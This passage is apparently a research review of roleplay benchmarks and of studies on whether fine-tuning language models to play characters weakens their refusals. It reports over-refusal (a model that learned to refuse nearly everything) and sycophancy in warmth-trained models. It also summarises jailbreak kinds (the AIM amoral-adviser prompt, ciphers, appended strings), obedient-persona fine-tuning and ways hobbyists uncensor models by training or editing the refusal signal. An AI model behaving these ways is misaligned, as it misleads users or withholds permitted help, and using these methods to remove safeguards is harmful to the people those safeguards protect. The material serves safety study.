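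In an invented example, the reference answer for a pirate is "Aye, the ship sails at dawn, matey", which has seven words. The flat reply "The ship sails at dawn" shares five words with it and scores 10/12, or 83%. "Arr, we weigh anchor when the sun comes up, matey" shares only "the" and "matey" and scores 4/17, or 24%, although most people would say it sounds more like a pirate.

Of RoleBench's three scores, only CUS and SPE have much to do with character fidelity. CUS compares a reply with answers in the character's style, and SPE compares it with answers about the character's life and knowledge. RAW compares it with non-roleplay answers to the general instructions, so it measures whether the model got the answer right.

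Several results suggest that even those two are rough measures. GPT-4 wrote six answers to each general instruction. Five served as references, and the sixth was scored against them as a competitor. It got only 57.6 out of 100 on CUS for the English characters, which is roughly how closely GPT-4's answers to the same instruction match each other. A Llama model trained on dialogue from film and television scripts averaged 8.1 over the three scores, against 16.9 for the same model without that training. Wang and colleagues blame noisy scripts, which may be right, but a metric that rewards similarity to GPT-4's answers would also penalise a model for writing like a film script. Models that hobbyists train on forum roleplay could be penalised in the same way.

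Human preferences didn't follow the scores closely either. Three graduate students compared replies from several models with GPT-4's. One of these models was RoleLLaMA, a small Llama model that Wang and colleagues had trained on RoleBench. The students preferred its replies to GPT-4's 52% of the time, although its average overlap score was lower (36.2, compared with 47.7 for GPT-4).

These results include no hobbyist roleplay fine-tunes. The closest model is Character.AI's commercial one, which averaged 39.3 on a smaller set of 500 questions that the team had to enter by hand.

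Wang and colleagues deleted every sample answer in RoleBench that refused or revealed that the speaker was an AI. A model that refuses a question therefore loses nearly all the points, even if it refuses in character, because there is almost nothing for its answer to match. This matters little as long as the questions are harmless, and the general instructions mostly are.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, avoided the circularity by taking character scores from RoleBench and refusal rates from AdvBench and other sets of harmful prompts. However, their roleplay score averages RAW and SPE and omits CUS, the one measure of speaking style. Giving Llama 3 8B Instruct a character description raised its average only from 19.6 to 21.5, while fine-tuning on RoleBench raised it to 27.3.

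Some of that larger gain may come from learning to write shorter answers. RoleBench answers average about 30 words, and assistants tend to write more. A reply that matches 20 words of a 30-word reference scores 67% if it is 30 words long and 27% if it is 120. A model that learned only to match the length of RoleBench answers could therefore score higher without getting better at playing a character.

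RoleBench also tests one question at a time, so it can't measure whether a model stays in character throughout a conversation. Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2025) object in *RMTBench* that most roleplay benchmarks reduce conversation to isolated questions and answers. Their benchmark has 80 characters and over 8,000 rounds of dialogue, and focuses on whether the model gives users what they want.

### Simulated users and judges that are models

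*PingPong* (Gusev, 2024) uses simulated conversations instead of reference answers. One language model plays the character and another plays the user. Several judge models then score how well the first model stayed in character, how entertaining it was and how fluently it wrote. They flag refusals separately.

The separation of refusals from character scores seems to work at least partly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused in 28% of its English dialogues (about 18 of 64) and still scored near the top for staying in character. If every dialogue containing a refusal had received a zero, the model's score could not have exceeded 72%. But the judges may still have marked down those 18 dialogues somewhat. Comparing one model's character scores in dialogues with and without a refusal would give some idea of how much, though the scenes that provoke refusals may also be harder to act.

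PingPong's refusal ratio mostly measures over-refusal, because Gusev wrote the scenes for a general audience and the player's instructions forbid refusing. It is therefore not a refusal rate in the sense used here. A fine-tune could reduce the ratio to zero by losing its needless refusals and still decline every dangerous request. The instruction may also change how often a model refuses, as the system prompt for W/10 did.

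Gusev's tests included a community merge, Gemma 2 Ataraxy 9B, but a merge has no single parent model to compare it with.

A separate refusal flag also needs a definition that works for characters. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) instructs its judge to count a reply as a refusal only if it plainly expresses unwillingness or inability to do the task, and to disregard sarcasm, criticism and the character's voice. The smuggler who says no would count, but one who keeps complaining about the tide instead of answering probably wouldn't, since digressive replies count as attempts to answer. This definition is much better than searching for stock apologies, but it would still miss some of the most natural in-character refusals.

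### Stable values across contexts

The *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2024) measures something closer to repeatability. A model simulates a population of characters and, as each one, fills in psychological questionnaires about ten basic values, such as tradition, power and benevolence. It then answers the same questions again in other contexts, for example after a game of chess.

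The main measure is rank-order stability, which is how well the characters' order on each value holds when the context changes. If Joan of Arc cares more about tradition than Elvis does in one conversation, she should still do so in the next. Suppose four characters rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in one context and 2, 1, 3, 4 in another. Spearman's rank correlation, a standard way to compare two orderings, is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is each character's change in rank and n is the number of characters. In this example it is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0, while a dummy entry on the leaderboard scores −0.009.

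A model could get a perfect score on this test while getting every character wrong, as long as it always ranked their values in the same order, such as Elvis being more pious than Joan. But it would score poorly if it played every character as the same cheerful assistant, because the characters would then have no stable order. Refusals have little effect on the score, since a model has no need to decline a question about whether tradition matters.

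Three community roleplay fine-tunes appear on the leaderboard, all by TheDrummer. The table sets each beside an official model of about the same size.

| Community fine-tune | Stability | Official model of similar size | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nautilus-70B v0.1 | 0.719 | Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Instruct | 0.799 |
| Cydonia-22B v1.2 | 0.493 | Mistral Small 3.1 24B Instruct | 0.685 |
| Ministrations-8B v1 | 0.349 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.554 |

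All three score lower, which is a little surprising for models tuned to play characters. But size explains only part of how models score here, and most of these comparisons don't match a fine-tune with its base model. Mistral Small 3.1 came out after Cydonia v1.2, and Ministrations isn't a Llama model. Nautilus appears to descend from Nemotron, a version of Llama that Nvidia had tuned further, although the leaderboard doesn't list base models. If it does, roleplay training lowered its stability score by 0.08. That is close to the change from Mistral's own update of its Large model between July and November 2024, which wasn't roleplay training and lowered the score by 0.073, from 0.779 to 0.706.

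It is still the clearest comparison of coherence between a fine-tune and its parent model in any of these benchmarks, and it suggests that roleplay fine-tuning doesn't necessarily make a model more coherent. The makers probably wouldn't mind, because they tune for livelier prose and better scenes, which a questionnaire about values doesn't measure.

### What human voters prefer

*RP-Bench*, a 2026 project by the developer LeviTheWeasel, compares automated scores with readers' opinions of the roleplay. In its first arena, voters saw two replies to the same message and chose the better one. The project collected 2,013 votes from 338 voters, removed suspicious votes, and used the remaining 1,857 to calculate a chess-style Elo rating for each model.

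The best-known result is that language models judging roleplay don't agree with people. Rank correlations between human ratings and the LLM-judge methods range from −0.31 to −0.07. Taken at face value, this would undermine most roleplay benchmarks, including PingPong, though Gusev did check its judges against human annotators.

The evidence is weaker than it sounds, partly because only 11 of the 20 models have a rating from these single-reply votes. With 11 models, the correlation of −0.14 for the judge's overall score has a 95% interval of very roughly −0.7 to +0.5, so the judges could agree with people moderately well and still produce that number by chance. The human ratings are also uncertain. Their 95% intervals, as given by the project, are about 260 points wide, so a model rated exactly average might really win anywhere from about 32% to 68% of its contests with average opponents.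 The project also reports that the top models are statistically tied.

A separate test found a fault in the judges without relying on human votes. LeviTheWeasel had a judge choose between the replies in 168 pairs, then do so again with each pair in the opposite order. In 64% of the pairs, the judge picked a different reply the second time. A judge that tossed a coin would do so in 50% of pairs, and one that always picked whichever reply came first would do so in 100%. The judge's decisions therefore depended heavily on the order of the replies, and judging each pair only once is close to worthless. This finding doesn't directly apply to judges that score one conversation at a time, as Gusev's do.

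In a second arena, voters read whole 12-turn dialogues before choosing. The 434 votes, from 116 voters, covered all 20 models and produced a very different ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been among the favourites for single replies, came last. GPT-4.1 went from the lowest of the 11 rated models to fifth of 20. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.13, which looks more like no relationship than the "inversion" the project describes.

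The correlation between the human voters and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, rose to +0.495 when both had seen full dialogues. A correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The voters and the judge both put two other Claude models at the top, so the judge's ranking need not reflect favouritism.

A plausible explanation is that a single reply shows whether the writing is vivid, while 12 turns also show whether the model repeats itself, forgets the scene or starts writing the user's lines. If so, only the longer test is much use for measuring persistence. Twelve turns is about the length of a typical chat, but many conversations in the PIPPA data ran much longer.

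The second arena's ratings are even less precise than the first's. The interval for the top model, Claude Opus 4.7, is 1,416 to 1,847, and the interval for the bottom model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is 1,194 to 1,546, so even the highest and lowest models' intervals overlap. LeviTheWeasel calibrated the benchmark on roughly 12 chats by about five users, and warns that the results reflect those participants' tastes.

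RP-Bench doesn't isolate whether a model stays in character either. Its automated scores cover tone, engagement, purple prose, recycled descriptions and whether the model takes over the user's character. Voters can prefer one dialogue without giving a reason, so a model could win by being funnier while drifting from its character card. RP-Bench has no refusal score. All 20 models it tests are developers' own releases rather than community fine-tunes, so it provides no evidence on whether hobbyists' training works.

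### Which scores can be compared with refusal rates

The stability scores from Kovač and colleagues are the safest choice because a model's willingness to help with harmful requests has almost no way to affect them. But they measure only repeatability, so a study that relied on them would not test fidelity or persistence.

RoleBench's CUS and SPE scores can also be compared with a model's refusal rate, provided the refusal rate comes from different prompts, as it did for Zhao and colleagues. RAW shouldn't count as a character score. A researcher could reduce the effect of length by limiting the parent model and the fine-tune to replies of the same length.

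PingPong's character score can be used, but with more care. Its scenes are mild, so a model that refuses only dangerous requests should lose no points, but one that over-refuses might also lose points for acting. The researcher should measure the refusal rate on a proper set of harmful requests, then check whether the result holds without the dialogues that contain a refusal. Votes on whole dialogues, like those in RP-Bench, need the same check, because a voter who dislikes a refusal will vote against the model however well it acted.

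W/10 can't serve as the coherence measure, because refusals lower it.

PlotPoints, a newer leaderboard from the roleplay software company RoleCall Studios, has a suitable layout because it shows craft and willingness to write intimacy and graphic violence as separate results. The company has scored 70 models on the first and 58 on the second. Willingness to write a bloody fight scene is very different from willingness to explain how to make a poison, so the second column would need to be replaced with a test of real harm.

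PlotPoints doesn't yet cover community fine-tunes either. RoleCall Studios want to include them, but they run every model through OpenRouter to keep conditions equal, and they haven't found a comparable service that hosts many fine-tunes. They worry that differences in setup would skew the results without being noticed. The concern is fair, since a chat template alone can change refusals a lot, but a researcher can avoid most of the problem by running a parent model and its fine-tune on the same machine.

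Only three stability scores are currently available for correlating coherence with refusal across community models. All three are for models from a single maker, and only one of those models has a likely parent on the same leaderboard.

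## Does training a model to play a character weaken its refusals?

Almost no released fine-tunes have usable scores for both coherence and refusal, but researchers can produce such pairs by training one parent model on characters they choose and counting refusals before and after. Zhao and colleagues did this for 95 characters. On average, their models refused about a quarter fewer harmful requests than the parent, but the reduction ranged from almost nothing to roughly three quarters, depending on the character.

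### One parent, 95 characters

Zhao and colleagues started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, the assistant version of a small Meta model. They trained a separate copy for each character, going once through that character's sample answers in RoleBench. They then gave each copy the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply explicitly rejected the request.

The mean roleplay score rose from 19.62 to 27.32, while the mean refusal rate fell from 98.46% to 74.78%. The parent declined 512 of the 520 requests and the average copy declined about 389. The roleplay score relies on word overlap, which is a poor measure of acting, so the fall in refusals is the more solid result. The average also hides very large differences between characters:

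| Character | Refusal rate after training |
|---|---|
| Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street* | 23.5% |
| Gaston, the conceited hunter in *Beauty and the Beast* | 44.7% |
| Stephen Hawking, the physicist | 88.9% |
| Queen Catherine, a shrewd and dutiful monarch | 94.0% |

The parent model refused between 91% and 98% of requests, depending on the test set, so the Queen Catherine copy's refusal rate fell little or not at all. This roughly fits the fourth hypothesis, that the effect of playing a character depends on the character. Zhao and colleagues report only average roleplay scores, though, so readers can't check whether the Freddy Krueger copy refused less because it played Freddy Krueger better.

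The Krueger effect is surprisingly large, given that RoleBench consists mainly of everyday questions answered in a character's voice. Zhao and colleagues also tested the parent without training, using a system prompt that told it to play a character who ignores religious, moral and legal limits. Its refusal rate on BeaverTails fell from 91% to 63%. Training on Krueger's dialogue apparently removed more refusals than this explicit instruction did, but the comparison is rough because Zhao and colleagues don't name the test set behind the figures for individual characters. They also give no refusal rate for the untrained parent with an ordinary character description, so we can't tell how much of the loss such a description can cause by itself.

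A model that doesn't refuse hasn't necessarily helped. Asked about making bullets for a home-printed gun, the Hawking copy remarked that carbon fibre is a poor material for bullets and suggested something like steel, which isn't a refusal but is hardly a set of instructions. Asked what would happen if the user gave their mother bleach to drink, the Gaston copy laughed and boasted about its own drinking. The parent model had explained at length why bleach can kill. That answer is much safer but isn't a refusal either, so comparing refusal rates wouldn't show that Gaston's answer was worse.

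### Does more roleplay ability mean fewer refusals?

If gaining roleplay ability weakens refusals, a parent model that gains more of it from the same training should lose more refusals. Zhao and colleagues tested three parent models on ten of the characters, choosing four with mostly positive personalities, four with mostly negative ones and two that were hard to classify. They averaged the refusal rate over three sets of harmful requests, AdvBench, BeaverTails and HEx-PHI. They ran the whole experiment twice, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA.

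| Parent model | Full: roleplay score | Full: refusal rate | LoRA: roleplay score | LoRA: refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +5.1 | −22.1 points | +6.1 | −11.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | +7.6 | −13.0 | +7.7 | −11.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +8.7 | −6.7 | +9.5 | −12.4 |

With full fine-tuning, the model with the largest roleplay gain lost the fewest refusals, the opposite of what we would expect from a trade-off. This is weak evidence, because with only three models a perfect reversal of the expected order would occur by chance one time in six. The parent models also differ in size, original training data and how their developers taught them to refuse, and any of these differences could explain the order.

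The LoRA results are a better reason for doubt, because the pattern disappears. All three parents lost between 11 and 12.5 points on refusals, however much they gained in roleplay. Llama and Gemma both got higher roleplay scores from LoRA than from full fine-tuning, but Llama lost about half as many refusals with LoRA, while Gemma lost nearly twice as many. So each point gained in roleplay, at least as RoleBench measures it, doesn't seem to come with a fixed loss of refusals.

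### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Zhao and colleagues tried five kinds on each parent and its ten copies. With full fine-tuning, the average refusal rate under attack fell from 78.8% to 46.1% for Llama, but rose from 45.6% to 47.3% for Qwen and from 30.4% to 35.9% for Gemma. The researchers write that resistance "improves notably" after fine-tuning, which doesn't describe their Llama results.

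The improvements were mostly on attacks that hide the request in a cipher or in computer code. Gemma's refusal rate on cipher attacks rose from 25% to 77.5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that roleplay training made the models worse at decoding such messages. If so, the models became safer against these attacks only because they lost a skill, and restoring that skill might also restore the vulnerability.

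Llama's results were different for attacks written in plain language. One of these, AIM, asks the model to act as an amoral, scheming adviser. The parent refused every AIM request, while the fine-tuned copies refused 53%. Some of that drop was to be expected, because the copies also refused fewer requests without any jailbreak. Gemma's refusal rate against AIM hardly changed (6% before fine-tuning and 7.5% after). The AIM results are therefore weak evidence that practice at playing one character makes a model readier to accept another from the user. An attack that appends a computer-generated string of text worked better on the fine-tuned copies of all three parents.

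### SaRFT

Zhao and colleagues also developed SaRFT (Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning), a way to train characters with less damage to safety. They reason that some of a character's sample answers teach the character, while others mostly teach the model to be unsafe. SaRFT identifies the risky answers and limits how much the model changes in response to them.

To find them, it uses the untrained parent in three conditions. The reference, π<sub>ref</sub>, has no system prompt. The role version, π<sub>role</sub>, has the character's profile. The unsafe version, π<sub>unsafe</sub>, has the same profile plus instructions to flatter, lie and disregard moral and legal limits. For each training question x with sample answer y, SaRFT calculates

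s<sub>role</sub> = log[π<sub>role</sub>(y | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x)] and s<sub>unsafe</sub> = log[π<sub>unsafe</sub>(y | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x)].

Each score measures how much a prompt raises the probability of that answer. SaRFT puts the example in the risky subset, D<sub>h</sub>, if s<sub>unsafe</sub> is greater than s<sub>role</sub>. Suppose the profile makes one of Gaston's answers 4 times as likely as it was without a prompt, and the unsafe instructions make it 6 times as likely. The scores are log 4 = 1.39 and log 6 = 1.79, so the answer goes into D<sub>h</sub>. Because both scores have the same denominator, an answer goes into D<sub>h</sub> whenever it is more likely with the unsafe instructions than with the profile alone, and no one has to label it as harmful.

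This rule selected 41% of Gaston's examples and 20% of Hawking's. Zhao and colleagues read some of them and found that Gaston's risky answers were more abrasive and exaggerated than the rest. Hawking's risky answers had fewer signs of his character, which suggests answers that sounded more like Hawking tended to be safer.

SaRFT then trains the model on all the examples with the loss

L = L<sub>CE</sub> + λL<sub>KL</sub>.

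L<sub>CE</sub> is the usual fine-tuning loss, which rewards the model for imitating the sample answers. L<sub>KL</sub> is a penalty that applies only to examples in D<sub>h</sub>. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the parent's. On these risky examples, the model therefore learns to imitate the answer while the penalty keeps it close to the parent's behaviour. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Zhao and colleagues chose it separately for each character and parent.

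The results for Llama with full fine-tuning, averaged over the ten characters, were:

| Version | Roleplay score | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 21.5 | 95.1% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 26.6 | 73.0% |
| SaRFT | 26.9 | 87.1% |
| SaRFT's penalty on a random subset | 25.6 | 82.9% |
| Plain fine-tuning with ROSE | 23.7 | 94.5% |

SaRFT recovered 14 of the 22 points that plain fine-tuning lost, without lowering the roleplay score. With LoRA, it kept Llama's refusals at 93.6%, versus 83.3% with plain fine-tuning, but the roleplay score was about a point lower.

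The random-subset result is the most informative. When Zhao and colleagues applied the penalty to the same number of randomly chosen examples, they still got about 70% of SaRFT's benefit, and even 82.3% when they drew only from examples that SaRFT had rated as harmless. So most of the improvement comes from keeping the model close to its parent on some of the data, and identifying the risky answers adds another four or five points. This makes it less likely that a few harmful lines cause most of the damage.

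ROSE needs no training. While the model writes, ROSE compares each possible next token's probability under a normal prompt and under a deliberately unsafe one, and suppresses tokens that the unsafe prompt makes more likely. It restored nearly all the refusals but kept less than half of the roleplay gain. SaRFT's results suggest that much of the conflict between roleplay and refusal depends on the training method, though ROSE's results alone might have made it seem unavoidable.

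### Ordinary fine-tuning also lowers refusals

This evidence doesn't show how much of the loss is due to roleplay. Many kinds of harmless training can weaken refusals, and Zhao and colleagues didn't train a comparison group on material without characters.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful replies. The researchers also trained the models on only ten examples of what they called identity-shifting data, which is closer to roleplay. In these examples, none of which had harmful content, the model takes on the identity of an absolutely obedient agent and agrees to follow orders. After enough passes through the examples, both models complied with most of the harmful requests in the test.

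Fine-tuning on identity-shifting data is close to a pure test of persona training, because ten examples teach a model very little except which character to play. The character in this experiment is defined by obedience, so the result shows that training a persona can remove refusals, but not whether a pirate or a nurse persona would do the same.

Later work suggested that the effect of ordinary data is real but hard to measure. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Alpaca and Dolly, after removing any safety-related questions. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which change random details such as the order of the examples, and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. With a further experiment, this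 gave them 150 copies to test on SORRY-Bench.

Every combination of model and dataset complied with more harmful requests after training, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, copies of Llama trained on Dolly with the same settings complied with 73% to 82% of the requests depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. Fraser and colleagues describe both parent models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the base versions. If they used base models, some of the increase may have come from the models learning to answer questions at all.

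Seed variation on this scale couldn't explain Zhao and colleagues' main result, which averages 95 separate training runs. It could easily explain the five-point gap between Hawking and Queen Catherine, since Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs for individual characters. The 70-point gap between Queen Catherine and Freddy Krueger is far too large for seed variation to explain.

In a further experiment, Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on those. This did much less damage than training on the original answers, and one pass through the self-written Dolly answers even made the model slightly safer. The damage therefore seems to come from new content or style in the data rather than from fine-tuning itself. That is a bad sign for roleplay, because a pirate's dialogue differs from an assistant's normal output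 much more than another set of polite answers does. It also means that roleplay data could reduce refusals because it is unfamiliar, and not because of the character.

*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing the missing comparison group. The researchers trained four parent models on ordinary conversations, using LoRA and three other lightweight methods, and tested the results on HEx-PHI. They discarded models that had broken down or could no longer hold a decent conversation. Among the remaining 235, the average safety score fell by 2.58 points out of 100, which wasn't statistically significant, and models trained with LoRA tended to score slightly higher than their parents.

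Zhao and colleagues also used two of the parents, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. In Taraghi and colleagues' tests, Llama was fairly stable and Qwen improved a little. When Zhao and colleagues trained them on characters with LoRA, both models' refusal rates on HEx-PHI fell by about 12 points. This suggests that character data does more harm than ordinary chat, but the studies differ in other ways too. Zhao and colleagues used a larger LoRA, of rank 32 instead of 4. They also counted refusals, whereas Taraghi and colleagues counted replies that a classifier judged safe, which might include a silly answer from Gaston that isn't a refusal.

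Gemma's results also differ between the studies, which is another reason not to rank the parent models. Gemma lost the fewest refusals in Zhao and colleagues' full fine-tuning but was the only parent model with a significant decline in Taraghi and colleagues' study, although that study used an older Gemma.

A good part of the loss in refusals probably depends on the character rather than on the training procedure alone. The Queen Catherine copy went through the same procedure as the Freddy Krueger copy and still refused 94% of requests. If the procedure alone removed a quarter of refusals, her copy should have lost a similar share, unless playing a dutiful queen happened to restore them.

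A direct test would take little work, because RoleBench already includes plain answers to its general instructions. A researcher could train one copy of a model on the plain answers and another on a character's answers to the same questions, with several seeds for each. The difference in refusals between the two would be a much better estimate of the roleplay's effect.

### Warmth and agreeableness

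Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran a comparison of this kind for warmth, a personality trait that many companies want in their assistants. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, they rewrote the replies in a set of real conversations to be warmer while trying to keep the same content, then trained five models on the result, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o. The warm models were wrong more often, by an average of 7.4 percentage points across tests of facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, and were more likely to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs.

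Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning itself had lowered accuracy by training three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. These models were about as accurate as the originals or better, so the drop came mostly from the trait rather than the training procedure.

Unlike accuracy, the refusal rate on AdvBench was about the same in the warm models as in the originals, whereas Zhao and colleagues' copies had lost 24 points on the same requests. Training a new manner into a model therefore doesn't always weaken its refusals, even when it changes other behaviour a good deal. A friendly assistant is still an assistant, so becoming one may be a much smaller change for the model than playing Freddy Krueger.

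Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, got a less reassuring result. They followed the same rewriting procedure with four smaller models, and two of them became easier to talk into harmful answers. They also compared existing collections of conversations, using 1,431 examples from each. The table shows how often the models failed to refuse 300 harmful requests:

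| Training data | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% | 37% | 94% |
| EmpatheticDialogues, a set of sympathetic chats | 75% | 88% | 59% | 90% |
| Conversations with disagreeable users | 36% | 43% | 34% | 51% |

People low in agreeableness, one of the five traits in a standard model of personality, tend to be sceptical and blunt. In these conversations the disagreeable person is the user, so the results suggest that a model learns something from how its character gets on with other people. They don't show that a model trained to be disagreeable refuses more. In ordinary sympathetic chats, being kind nearly always coincides with going along with the other person. A character who stays kind while someone argues with it gives the model examples of being kind without going along.

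Cheung and Yang tested this by rewriting a single set of conversations in different ways. Making only the users disagreeable recovered much of the lost safety but generally made the models no warmer, or even colder. Rewriting the assistant's replies as well, to be warm and calming, kept that safety gain and restored the warmth. In all four models, this version refused more of the 300 requests than the version with ordinary warmth training, but only Llama's difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

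Cheung and Yang's scoring is a bigger weakness. They searched the replies for stock refusal phrases, and training a model to be calming may well teach it to apologise more. In one of their examples of a good reply, the model apologises, claims not to understand a request for torture methods, and offers to help if the user explains further. A reader might not call this a firm refusal. Ibrahim and colleagues found no change, while Cheung and Yang found harm. Both could be right, since they used different models and requests, but the phrase search makes the finding of harm harder to trust.

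### When character training raises refusals

The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* has the clearest case of roleplay training that went the other way. Researchers at Kuaishou, a Chinese video and games company, trained two Qwen3 models to play characters from one fictional world:

| Score out of 100 | 8B before | 8B after | 4B before | 4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the character description | 85.1 | 90.9 | 77.1 | 86.8 |
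| Refusing sexual requests | 95.2 | 97.9 | 91.0 | 97.2 |
| Avoiding political topics | 82.0 | 97.7 | 63.9 | 93.2 |

Both models improved at playing characters and at refusing. These are the company's own tests, and they cover sex and politics but not help with crimes, so the scores aren't comparable with AdvBench results. Many hobbyists would also count some of these refusals as faults. Still, the results suggest that learning to play characters doesn't necessarily weaken refusals about sex and politics.

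The most likely explanation is the training data. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the characters' lines, while another model played the user and sometimes had instructions to be uncooperative or to attack the character's rules. The Qwen models could therefore learn from characters who did not give in under pressure. RoleBench has no such examples because Wang and colleagues deleted every answer that refused. This fits PygmalionAI's experience with Metharme.

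The amount of refusing in the data can't explain the difference between Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine. Their data came from the same source, with refusals removed from both, yet one copy of the model kept its refusals and the other lost most of them. To separate the effect of the character from the effect of refusals in the data, a researcher could train a villain and a hero twice each, once with in-character refusals and once without. If the villain trained with refusals turned out as safe as the hero, makers could fix the problem by adding a few scenes in which the villain refuses.

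## What has happened to refusals in the fine-tunes people released?

Zhao and colleagues trained their own characters, so their results may not apply to the models that hobbyists upload. Nobody seems to have published a safety audit of released roleplay fine-tunes as a group. The closest evidence comes from an audit of other public fine-tunes, a study of uncensored models, and a few refusal counts that hobbyists posted for another reason. According to those counts, at least three roleplay models still refuse most of the harmful requests in a standard test set.

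### An audit without roleplay models

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared public fine-tunes with their parent models, mainly to test a patch that restores lost safety. In January 2026 they identified the four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with the most derivatives on Hugging Face, then collected 2,688 of their fine-tunes and adapters (small add-on files, such as LoRA corrections). A keyword search for terms about fine-tuning and safety cut these to 1,298. A language model then read each remaining model page and recorded whether it documented the task, training method, dataset and any safety measures. From the best-documented pages, Han and Takahashi hand-picked a varied set of 11 fine-tunes of a small Llama and a small Qwen model. They chose eight more fine-tunes, of models with 8 and 27 billion parameters, in the same way.

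None of the 19 is a roleplay model, and the selection procedure made that likely. For example, TheDrummer's page for Cydonia 24B v4.3 relies on testimonials to show the model is good, and a page like that would do badly on the four questions.

A model's safety score is the percentage of attempts to get harmful behaviour out of it that failed, averaged over five tests. These cover plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which hide instructions in text that the model has to process. The table shows how far each fine-tune's score was from its parent's, with a minus sign where the fine-tune was less safe:

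| What the maker trained or edited the model for | Change in safety score, in points |
|---|---|
| Writing code | −13.5, −13.3, −4.1, −3.1 |
| Removing refusals | −6.4, −1.9, −0.3, +3.8 |
| Calling software functions | −5.7, −1.1, +18.5 |
| Following instructions, using a dataset labelled harmful | −2.7, +3.3 |
| Detecting unsafe content | +0.5, +11.9 |
| General conversation, using a safety dataset | −14.2 |
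| Step-by-step instruction following | +6.2 |
| Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 |
| Changing political answers | +1.6 |

Twelve of the 19 fine-tunes scored lower than their parent models, but the average fall was only 1.2 points. Han and Takahashi's average for the small Llama family is larger, at 4.9 points, because they included Meta's base model, which never had assistant training. Without that model, the average fall in the family is 3.1 points.

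All four coding models became less safe, by an average of 8.5 points. The four models whose makers tried to remove refusals lost an average of 1.2 points. It seems unlikely that training on code damages refusals more than an edit meant to remove them. One possible explanation is that every model received a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, which may have affected some models more than others.

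The scoring is a bigger problem. Three language models acted as judges, each giving every reply one of two labels, and the majority label counted. All three agreed on 22.4% of the replies, less than the 25% expected from random labelling. Han and Takahashi calculated this agreement rate for patched copies of the models, but the same judges scored the unpatched ones. By majority vote, the patch raised the small Llama family's average safety score by 8.5 points. On nearly the same set of models, the gain was 12.1 points using only the Qwen judge's labels and −0.1 points using only those of either other judge.

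Some of the low scores probably reflect damage to the model rather than willingness to comply. The model whose score fell most (14.2 points) answered a request about encouraging drug use with an unrelated instruction to email someone their personal information. When asked for Pikachu's birthday, it replied with a question about the next full moon. One of the coding models answered the drug request with a long run of exclamation marks and digits, which the judges counted as a successful attack. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models had the same problem when they answered dangerous questions with a single letter.

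The largest gain is misleading as well. The function-calling model that gained 18.5 points on safety lost 29.7 on a separate score for answering harmless requests, so it mostly learned to refuse more of everything. Han and Takahashi treat the sizes of all these changes as rough, and they found that safety notes on a model's page were a poor guide to its score. Their audit shows that fine-tunes of the same parent can move in opposite directions, but not which kinds of training reduce refusals the most.

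### Models that people meant to uncensor

The changes are much larger where makers were trying to remove refusals. Lin and colleagues labelled 11,598 models uncensored and worked out how 98% of them were made. About three quarters of the 11,598 were compressed copies. Makers produced 1,620 by training, 744 by merging, and 548 by directly editing the internal refusal signal.

Of the 637 models with a listed dataset, makers trained 183 on ordinary conversations with refusals and ethical remarks filtered out, and 454 on data with harmful content. Lin and colleagues found that makers had collected 28 of the harmful datasets from websites, including Reddit, roleplay forums and Character.AI. Some roleplay logs therefore also serve as data for uncensoring models, which makes it harder to tell whether a maker removed a model's refusals on purpose or by accident.

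To measure the effect, Lin and colleagues sampled 12 models made by each method and gave them and their parent models 55 harmful requests. They counted replies that contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases. They also used GPT-4o to rate how harmful the replies were, from 1 to 5.

| How the maker produced the model | Replies without a refusal phrase: parents | Modified models | Harm rating: parents | Modified models |
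|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 21% | 78% | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| Editing the refusal signal | 13% | 68% | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| Merging | 62% | 66% | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Compression | 72% | 68% | 4.5 | 4.4 |

Training a model to be uncensored raised compliance by 57 points. Zhao and colleagues' characters complied with AdvBench requests about 24 points more often than their parent model, although RoleBench also contains no refusals. The requests and scoring differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model trained on characters usually keeps far more of its refusals than one trained never to refuse.

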